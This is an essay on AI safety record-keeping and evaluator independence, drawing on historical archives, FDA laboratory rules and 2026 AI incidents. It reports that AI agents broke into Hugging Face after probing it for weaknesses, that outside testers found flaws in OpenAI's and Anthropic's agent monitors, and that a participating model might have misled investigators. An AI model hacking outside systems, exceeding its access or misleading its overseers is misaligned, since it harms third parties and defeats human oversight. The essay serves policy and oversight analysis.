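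The system broke down in 1498, when the king's exclusion from the archive failed to protect a historian, Kim Il-son, from a colleague with a grudge. The colleague, a senior official directing the compilation of one reign's record, found that Kim had written critically about him. Word then reached the king of another passage in Kim's drafts, which implied that the king's great-grandfather had stolen the throne. The king demanded the drafts, officials gave him extracts, and he had Kim executed.

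After compiling a reign's record, the Joseon court washed the ink off the drafts. This protected the writers but prevented anyone from comparing the final version with the drafts. But when a rival faction came to power in the seventeenth century and rewrote the record of King Seonjo's reign, it kept the earlier version, so historians can still see what changed. The court also stored four sets of the records in different places, and only one survived the Japanese invasion of 1592.

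### How the State Department left out a coup

The State Department has published *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a series of government documents on foreign policy, since 1861. *Trump fires historians who put together unbiased accounts of U.S. foreign policy* (Inskeep, 2025) interviews James Goldgeier, a former member of the outside committee that advises on the series, about how it is produced. The department's historians choose documents from its own files and those of the Pentagon, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Council. They then submit the volume to those agencies, which decide what to declassify. The historians therefore have wide access but don't control what readers see.

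In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq. By the late 1980s the intelligence officers who had run the operation had described it in published memoirs. But the State Department's volume on Iran for 1951 to 1954, published in June 1989, left out the coup's organisers and had no printed warning that anything had been omitted.

The historian Bruce Kuniholm reviewed the volume for the advisory committee, and the American Historical Association (1990) published his summary. He wrote that someone relying on the documents would conclude that ordinary Iranians had grown tired of Mosaddeq and risen up spontaneously. The volume had no documents from 28 July to 11 August 1953, just before the coup. Kuniholm had worked at the department in 1979 and 1980 and read some of the proofs, so he knew that the published volume left out a record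 of a December 1952 meeting about whether the United States would help Britain to remove Mosaddeq. He called the volume a fraud, though he blamed political decisions and not the people who had compiled it.

The historians' office had put the share of documents removed at 2%. That figure may well be accurate, but it is a poor measure of how misleading the volume was. An AI developer could similarly publish 98% of its test results and leave out the few that would change a reader's mind.

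### Who made the cuts?

The State Department's declassification staff made most of the cuts to the volume, although most people, including Kuniholm, blamed the CIA, according to *“A Civil War in the Department,” 1986–1990*, a chapter in the Office of the Historian's history of the series. The staff worried about relations with Britain, and in 1983 they sent 139 documents to the British embassy for clearance with their proposed deletions marked. In 1984 they withheld 28 documents entirely and cut passages from 83 more. This left little for other agencies to remove when they reviewed the volume.

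The historians didn't know this because the department had moved the job of coordinating the reviews from them to the declassification staff in 1981. For years afterwards, the historians and the committee were wrong about the source of their problem. They would have seen their mistake if they'd had a log of who requested each cut and why.

The historians share the blame. President Reagan had ordered the department to publish faster, and by the mid-1980s the office had accepted leaving volumes incomplete in order to publish them on time. In 1988 the committee asked for at least a printed notice whenever a volume left out a major covert operation, as an earlier volume on Guatemala had done. An official later explained that a notice mentioning covert action would itself have been secret, but there is no evidence that the office ever tried to get one cleared.

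The office was a party to this dispute, so its description of the declassifiers deserves some caution. But it also criticises its own conduct and reports its opponents' arguments at length.

At the time, the historians belonged to the Bureau of Public Affairs, whose officials generally argued for letting the committee see more and warned that curbing it would be politically embarrassing. The declassification and management staff resisted. People who look after a reputation can sometimes see that an obviously incomplete account will damage it more than the truth would. But this reasoning applies only when outsiders are likely to notice the gap. They could notice it here because the coup's planners had written books about it, but few people outside an AI company would know that a test result was missing.

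### The adviser resigns and Congress acts

The advisory committee wanted to see the deleted material to judge whether the rest was misleading. The declassification staff reasonably objected that academic historians benefit professionally when governments release documents, that they aren't experts on the harm a release might do, and that one committee member had come close to disclosing classified information at a public panel. The department's management thought the committee was behaving like a pressure group. In 1988 Ronald Spiers, the under secretary for management, warned that he would revoke its charter if it became too much of a burden.

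In November 1989 an official went back on an offer to show the committee's chair, Warren Cohen, some of the withheld documents. Cohen resigned publicly the following February. His resignation and the Iran volume drew critical press coverage, and Congress took up the matter.

The first bill on the State Department's *Foreign Relations* series would have required an advisory committee's approval for most cuts, according to the Office of the Historian's *“Thorough, Accurate, and Reliable,” 1990–1991*. The department and the CIA objected, and Congress widened the grounds for withholding documents. The 1991 law, which appears in the U.S. Code as *General authority and contents of publication*, still requires a "thorough, accurate, and reliable" record within 30 years of the events and forbids editors to omit anything to conceal a defect in policy.

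The law also made the committee permanent. The Office of the Historian's *Charter of the Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation* requires six of the nine members to come from lists drawn up by professional associations, and none may be a government employee. Every year the committee must tell the secretary of state and Congress if deletions have made a volume misleading. The department can no longer keep this criticism to itself, although the committee can't restore a document.

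In 1993 the historians also got back the job of coordinating reviews by other agencies, according to the Office of the Historian's *Implementing the FRUS Statute, 1992–2002*. Even so, the department took until June 2017 to publish a second Iran volume that included the CIA's operational files. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) noted that some of the relevant records had been destroyed long before.

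### A new home in 2019 and an empty committee in 2025

In 2019 the department moved the historians out of Public Affairs and into the Foreign Service Institute, which trains diplomats. The Historical Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation* called this "a more natural fit". But the American Historical Association reported that the office published only two volumes that year, the fewest in over a decade, against a target of eight. The committee considered the main obstacle to be slow reviews by the Defense Department, which could still hold up publication after the move.

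On 30 April 2025, the White House dismissed all nine committee members by email. Goldgeier said nobody had told them why. Dvorak reports in *These historians oversee unbiased accounts of U.S. foreign policy* that an unnamed official said there was a plan to maintain the committee. The historians' professional society, SHAFR, complained to the department that a committee without members couldn't carry out its duties under federal law.

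That August the department cancelled the committee's September and December meetings and left the next one, in March 2026, undecided, according to PolicyRisk's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025). The charter calls for at least four meetings a year. The department also moved management of the committee to the assistant secretary of administration (PolicyRisk, *State Dept Hands Off Historical Docs Committee Management Duties*, 2025).

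It is too early to say whether the volumes have become less accurate, since the historians will be working on decades-old documents. But the Pentagon's test office followed a similar pattern that spring, losing most of its staff while keeping its legal duties. A law can make a committee permanent without making its members hard to remove. A developer that sets up a records committee should therefore decide who can dismiss its members, and require that person to give the board written reasons.

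### Safety laboratories and the named archivist

Readers of the historians' Iran volume could at least compare it with published memoirs, but a regulator usually has nothing to compare a toxicology report with. Industrial Bio-Test, near Chicago, was one of the largest laboratories in the United States testing drugs and chemicals on animals, and manufacturers paid it to produce the studies they needed for approval. In 1976 government investigators began to find fabricated results. Among other things, staff had replaced dead rats with new ones without recording it. In 1983 a jury convicted three of the company's former managers of fraud.

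The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with rules on laboratory practice, which took effect in 1979. They assume that a dishonest or careless laboratory can write a convincing final report, so they concentrate on the notes and specimens behind it:

- Staff must record data promptly and sign and date each entry. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and give a reason.
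- A quality assurance unit keeps a master list of all the laboratory's studies, inspects them while they are under way and checks the final report against the raw data.
- The laboratory must name a person responsible for the archive and limit who can enter it.

The quality unit must be entirely separate from the people running the study it checks. It can belong to the same company and report to the same management, and in a small laboratory, someone who checks one study may work on another. This provides much less independence than reporting to a board, but it costs little and is easy to inspect. An AI developer could apply the same rule to each model, so that nobody keeps the official record for a model they are helping to launch.

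The master list may be the most useful of these ideas for AI, because no one can remove an unwelcome test from it without leaving a gap. However, the rules don't guarantee a good study, since a quality unit can confirm that a report matches the data even when the study was badly designed.

### Statistics with a fixed release date

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Department of Labor, publishes monthly employment figures on dates it announces well in advance. Career staff compile the numbers, and the commissioner, a presidential appointee, doesn't control them. A few senior officials see the figures shortly before publication, but federal rules bar executive branch officials from commenting publicly until after the release. The bureau issues the numbers separately from any political statement about them.

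A fixed release date prevents officials from holding back a bad month's figures until after an election, or publishing a good month's early. It also makes a delay easy to notice. President Trump tested the rule on comments in June 2018 when, about an hour before a strong report came out, he wrote that he was looking forward to the employment figures.

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that someone had rigged the numbers. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed as commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

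The safeguards got the unwelcome figures published on time and kept them public, but they didn't protect the person responsible for publishing them. A dismissal like this may have its greatest effect on the next commissioner, who could be reluctant to change a method or defend a large revision even with a release calendar in place.

The complaint against McEntarfer was partly about revisions, which are a normal result of employers responding late. The bureau publishes the old and new figures together. OpenAI did something similar when it dated its corrections to the Astra system card. Critics who treat every correction as evidence of bad faith give companies a reason to stop publishing corrections.

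### The traffic OpenAI noticed in May

An organisation can also keep a record and fail to understand it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The paper's source is a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.

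OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only after Hugging Face had described the attack publicly on 16 July. The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* cites people interviewed by Reuters who said that staff confirmed the link from internal logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. So the logs contained the evidence OpenAI needed, and staff could find it within days once they knew what to look for. Four people told Reuters that the company runs several tests at once and sometimes produces more data than its monitoring can handle. OpenAI replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies".

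Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as 13 May (The Straits Times, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). Researchers said this went beyond what OpenAI had described in its August incident report, though they saw no sign that the May activity had led to a breach. OpenAI said it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings. It had already conceded that "some early signals" should have prompted an earlier response.

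None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI hid the traffic. Warnings are also easier to recognise after a disaster, and an outsider can't tell how much this one should have stood out without knowing how many odd network events the engineers dealt with that May. METR separately investigated the agents' behaviour, but the question for record-keeping is what happened to the engineers' observation after they made it.

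Neither the press accounts nor the paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues says whether anyone opened an incident entry in May, who owned it or who decided it could wait. The likely remedy depends on these details. If nobody wrote an entry, staff needed a lower threshold for reporting. If someone wrote one and closed it as minor, a person outside the team should have reviewed that decision. If it stayed open in a long queue, OpenAI needed more people to read the entries.

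A second reader could also compare entries across teams. NASA's engineers had the data on damaged O-rings before Challenger, but nobody had put it together. Similarly, a strange connection in one training run may look like a software fault until someone sees the same thing in three others.

### What an AI developer should write down

Software can record most of what happens in a test, so a company doesn't need someone taking notes in every meeting, but people still have to record what software can't capture, such as why a test was cancelled or what a manager said to a tester who asked for more time. The table lists the four most important kinds of record and a likely way each could go wrong.

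| Record | First author | Likely failure | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test logs | Software, with notes by the tester | A cancelled or unwelcome test disappears | A master list of tests, made before they start and kept by someone outside the launch team |
| Model versions | Software | A result gets attached to a different version, as in Meta's Llama 4 announcement | A fingerprint of the exact model stored with every score |
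| Objections | The person objecting | A manager rewords it, or adds it after the decision | The objector's own words, dated before the decision, with a written reply |
| Incidents | Whoever notices first | The team treats it as minor and closes it | A reviewer from another team decides when to close it |

In each case, whoever first writes the record should be close to the work. The Tang diarists missed the most important discussions because they had to leave the room, and a separate records office that receives only meeting summaries would miss them too. Engineers and testers can write the entries while someone else controls the archive. That person should have no power to rewrite entries and no responsibility for launches or publicity.

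The software should add corrections as new entries and leave the old ones in place. The company should keep a second copy of the log controlled by a different executive, since an administrator who can delete the log may work for a manager it embarrasses.

System cards and risk reports also need a release rule. A thirty-year deadline would be useless for AI because a model may be obsolete within a year. A developer could commit to publishing a card on the day of release and incident reports within a fixed number of days, with a notice wherever it has removed something for security reasons. The notice could read "We have withheld two results on biological risk", which would tell readers more than the State Department told them about Iran without revealing the results.

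### The legal cost of writing candidly

A frank record can hurt the company that keeps it. In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. If a model later harms someone, a tester's note that its safeguards didn't work could help prove that the company knew. Staff know this, so they may raise a concern by phone, copy a lawyer into ordinary messages to try to keep them confidential, or write "further work may be useful" when they mean that a safeguard failed. Wei Mo gave Emperor Wenzong essentially the same warning, that historians who fear their reader write less candidly.

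How much AI staff hold back for this reason is unknown and hard to measure, because nobody can count the notes people decided not to write. A company could get some idea by interviewing testers after a launch and checking how many of the concerns they mention appear in the log.

The FDA's laboratory rules contain a sensible compromise. Inspectors can examine a study's data and see when the quality unit inspected it, but they can't routinely read the unit's findings or the changes it recommended. The agency gave up some information so that the unit could criticise its own laboratory freely. An AI developer can't create the same protection by marking a document "confidential", because a court may still order its release. Lawmakers would have to decide which AI safety records deserve protection, and they should protect only the criticism. If the protection covered test results too, companies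 could use it to hide anything embarrassing.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest keeping objectors' names out of the public version of a decision record, which would protect junior staff but do little to reduce the company's liability. They also point out that a record can defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. A company that can show it considered a warning, ran two more tests and wrote down why it went ahead can defend itself better than one that can only say it was careful. This argument offers less reassurance to a company that ignored the warning, which has the strongest reason to discourage notes.

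Training staff to record specific facts can reduce the legal risk a little. "This launch is reckless" helps an opposing lawyer and gives the board little information. "The safeguard failed in 9 of 40 attempts. I asked for three more days on 4 June and the launch manager refused" is more useful to the board and harder to take out of context. If the safeguard then failed in use, the record would still be damaging in court, however it was written.

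Companies also reduce their exposure by deleting messages after a set period, much as the Joseon court washed its drafts. This is often reasonable for casual chat, but companies should keep test logs, objections and incident records long enough to cover harms that appear late, and the launch team shouldn't be able to shorten that period. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to stop deleting relevant records, and a court can penalise it if it doesn't. But that duty may begin only after the harm, when the company may already have deleted the note that would have explained it.

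## Can outside evaluators working inside a company supply independence?

A developer can give its testers a separate manager, a protected budget and an archive that nobody can rewrite, but it still employs them. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let staff from other organisations work in their offices and examine their internal systems. In principle, this gives evaluators an insider's access while they still report to their own organisations.

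*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, uses the term "embedded assessment" for an evaluation that outsiders carry out inside a company. The evaluators get roughly the same access as employees who do similar risk work, and they usually work on the developer's premises. Most earlier outside evaluators had only remote access to a model. They could measure how the model responded to their test questions, but not whether the company's monitors would catch it misbehaving or whether anyone read the alerts.

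An embedded evaluator is clearly independent of the deployment chain on the first of the six matters, because another organisation manages her. She is also independent on the second, unless the developer pays that organisation. Her independence on the other four depends on what the developer agrees to.

### Two pilots and an investigation

In March 2026 METR sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic's staff had missed.

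METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to run a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They also found new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

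These results are encouraging because both companies already had staff working on safety. But people whose only task is to break a system usually find something, and there is no comparison with what the companies' own employees would have found with three weeks free for the same task. The pilots are therefore better evidence for bringing in a fresh attacker than for requiring that the attacker come from outside the company.

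METR and Redwood also investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, write that they planned two days at OpenAI and the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. They took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they would study, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

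The investigation didn't cover three other topics METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how good the company's own inquiry was. So the investigators could explain what happened in July, but a director deciding whether to train another such model would mostly need answers to the questions that were left out.

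In some respects, the evaluators had much less access than an employee. They had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves, and they couldn't query the main model in the attack (OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either). On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, after they had pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. They revised their report substantially after each return visit, so it would have been much thinner if OpenAI had held them to the original two days.

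Three people couldn't read all this material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Evaluators can therefore depend on a company's products even when its managers don't control them.

### The September pledges and the negotiations

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators and said they should publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. At the end of the month, leading AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that included independent evaluation but no details of how to do it.

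The companies were less generous in private, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and one proposal would have had company employees watch them work.

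Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said evaluators it already knew would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But in the summer's monitoring pilot, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions, although they said they expected more openness in future.

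Companies have some legitimate reason to worry about secrets, but the secrets are hard to separate from the findings. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. A competitor might well want that information, but so would a reader trying to understand why the model behaved as it did.

In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, which also raised a question about financial independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites the partnership as a case of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. Accenture also advises large companies on adopting AI, so it may have commercial reasons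 beyond any evaluation fee to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

Anthropic has since set a standard that its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"). To judge whether Faculty meets that standard, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic pays Faculty and what other business Anthropic does with Accenture.

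### Anthropic's terms with METR

Anthropic announced a more ambitious arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

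Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. To limit leaks, the team works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Starting with limited access is understandable for security reasons, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to make its first report agreeable to the company.

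By early November, METR had published reviews of two sections of the August risk report. As in its earlier reviews, it was assessing documents that Anthropic had written. The new terms will face a harder test when METR wants to publish something damaging that it found itself.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave. It promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

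Apollo's terms are the most fully described, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six Apollo staff will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. They will test four claims, including that training didn't reward such behaviour and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

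This protects the conclusion better than the evidence. Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on Apollo's reputation, even for findings they could otherwise verify.

A stricter rule applies to interviews. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a certain reward in training taught a model to hide its mistakes. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from training records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. A rule like this is sensible because engineers can be wrong and a casual remark is poor evidence. But a manager may have given the reason for cancelling a test only in conversation, and OpenAI can then keep that reason out of the report by declining to confirm it.

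OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about her managers is therefore unlikely to take it to them.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

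The other three agreements vary a lot. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and set its own priorities within it. According to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, using models, documents and researchers that the company has approved in advance.

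Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right. The work may make the models safer, but it isn't much of a check on the company.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI on the six matters of independence.

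| Matter | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Daily management | METR | Apollo |
| Pay and promotion | METR | Apollo |
| Choice of tests | METR | Apollo, for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Access | Close to that of risk assessment staff, with a few exclusions | Selected models and records; approved staff; no Slack |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | No redaction merely for bad news; limits on evidence and on what staff say |
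| Stop authority | None announced | None announced |

Only the left-hand column comes close to what Altman promised in September. Apollo called its pilot a first step towards broader rights. The comparison makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because it sets the company's best arrangement beside one of four at OpenAI, and SecureBio has weaker publication rights than Apollo.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

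Access to staff is only useful if the staff feel able to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who worked on safety and alignment, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

OpenAI first accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company later told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

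Each of the three gave a different account of the firing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which she said she had once needed for work and couldn't get the IT staff to remove.

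Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was his warnings that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying "talking to METR was my job".

Outsiders can't settle this. Wang's account suggests that at least one case involved something besides contact with evaluators, but it doesn't show that she did anything wrong. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing more confidential information, but it could still give that evidence to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The three addressed a letter about their concerns to that committee.

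The dismissals could discourage staff from talking, whichever side is right. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were confused, afraid to speak, and worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to the three or to outside groups. He is a party to the dispute, so his account of their mood calls for some caution. But an engineer who hears that the evaluators' main contact lost his job over how he spoke to them, and doesn't know what the contact did wrong, has good reason to say less.

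The three also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so the worst of what they feared didn't happen. Korbak nevertheless described Altman's September pledge as an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

### Continuous presence and the risk of capture

Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessments should be continuous, because models and safeguards change too quickly for occasional visits. Evaluators who stay can check whether a fix worked, which METR and Redwood hadn't done at OpenAI when they published. They can also start investigating an incident at once, without first negotiating access and learning how the systems work. Charnock and colleagues also recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact, and would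 have to give the evaluators a reason whenever it refused them information.

Kalkar and colleagues see danger in the same trend. Developers hold the data, logs and models that evaluators need, so they largely decide what evaluators assess, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. If evaluation on these terms becomes normal, outside checking may serve the companies. They cite the GovAI paper as a sign of this trend.

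Some evidence already supports their concern. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had edited the structure, emphasis and tone of the Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said the company had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledged that when drafting, editing and redacting the report, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

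That is a mild and honestly reported form of the favour-trading that Tirole described, with future access as the favour. Money doesn't explain it, since METR took no fee from OpenAI. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it could probably lose a developer's goodwill without financial trouble, but it needs that goodwill to do embedded work.

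A longer stay could make an evaluator more or less independent. An evaluator with a permanent right of access has less need to please the company than one hoping to be invited back. But she will also make friends there, which Tirole would expect to encourage collusion. A developer could give the evaluating organisation a long contract while the organisation rotates the people it sends. Rotation would reduce some of the familiarity that makes continuous assessment attractive.

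### Is an evaluator without stop authority only an auditor?

None of these agreements is known to let an outsider halt a training run or a release. A sceptic could say that such an evaluator is only an auditor, who can watch the company make a dangerous decision and describe it afterwards.

This is largely correct, but an evaluator who, like an internal auditor, takes no part in release decisions has less reason to defend them later. It would also be odd to give the final say over a product to an unelected nonprofit working under a contract the developer wrote.

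Outside evaluators need a direct route to someone who can stop a deployment. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, this would give the committee a source of information other than leadership. It would do less at Anthropic if concerns went only to the trust, which has no known veto.

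If a developer releases a model every two months, a quarterly report may describe a danger in a model that is already on sale. The evaluator would need to be able to write to the board on the day she finds the problem, without waiting for the developer to agree on redactions, which only the public version needs.

### What the company's own staff still have to do

Outside evaluators examine a small part of a developer's work. The monitoring pilots used one or two people for three weeks, whereas a developer's own staff have to test every important checkpoint and respond to alarms at night. If a company cut its internal team because METR's evaluators were working there, it would probably find fewer problems.

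Embedded evaluators also work largely from material that insiders have produced. SecureBio is reviewing a chapter that Anthropic wrote, Transluce will look for gaps in tests that OpenAI designed, and METR based its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on documents and answers from the company. A reviewer can find a bad argument in such material fairly easily, but will have more trouble noticing that the company planned a test and never ran it, unless the company keeps a master list of tests.

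Poor records also use up outside evaluators' limited time. In the Hugging Face investigation, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues had to develop their own way of estimating them during the second visit. Better logs would have left the evaluators more of their six days for the questions that only they were free to pursue.

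Good records would also make OpenAI's rule about interviews less restrictive. Apollo can publish what an engineer says about a cancelled test only if the company confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If the engineer recorded the cancellation and the reason on the day, and the agreement gives Apollo access to that record, Apollo doesn't need to rely on the interview.

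## What do laws, standards and published proposals say about placement?

METR and Apollo work inside AI companies under agreements that the companies can decline to renew. A law would be harder to escape, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate how developers check their models. None of the laws discussed here specifies who an evaluator must report to. A voluntary EU code comes closest to a placement rule, but companies can comply with it in other ways. Older rules for nuclear plants, drug factories and banks give checkers more independence or more power, but still leave companies a lot of freedom over reporting lines.

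| Rule | Legal force | Where internal checkers must sit | Their power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | In one accepted arrangement, under an executive who doesn't run research or product | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not specified | None |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Not specified | None |
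| Illinois SB 315 | In stages from January 2027 | Not specified, but an outside auditor reviews internal controls | None |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Not specified | None known |
| US nuclear quality rule | Binding | High enough to resist cost and schedule | Can raise problems and verify repairs |
| US drug quality rule | Binding | Not specified | Can reject any batch |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Advice from supervisors | Generally apart from a model's developers and users | Can restrict a model's use |

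### The EU code and the head of research

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice or by other appropriate means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

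That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), includes a recommended way to divide up responsibility for risk:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own it.
- Another executive supports and monitors them, which includes conducting risk assessments. This person "must not also be responsible" for core activities such as research and product development.
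- Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole system is adequate.

This structure is the Three Lines Model with a board added above the three lines. A company that adopts all four parts automatically meets this section of the code, while one that arranges things differently may still meet it but would have to show that it does. Smaller companies face lighter requirements for oversight, monitoring and assurance, but not for ownership of the risk.

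OpenAI's July 2026 merger doesn't fit the recommended arrangement easily. Amelia Glaese is vice president of research and safety, so she couldn't be the executive who monitors research. OpenAI could give that role to somebody else and treat Glaese's safety staff as part of the first line, or it could argue that its Safety Advisory Group fills the role. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to judge, because the officer approves deployments and it is unclear whether that counts as responsibility for product development.

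The separation applies to executives, so testers could still sit among researchers and see every checkpoint, as long as the executive responsible for their risk assessments doesn't also run research.

Signatories also agree that their boards and senior managers will oversee the resources these people get, including staff, money, information and computing power. The code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These are only examples, so signatories don't have to run such surveys.

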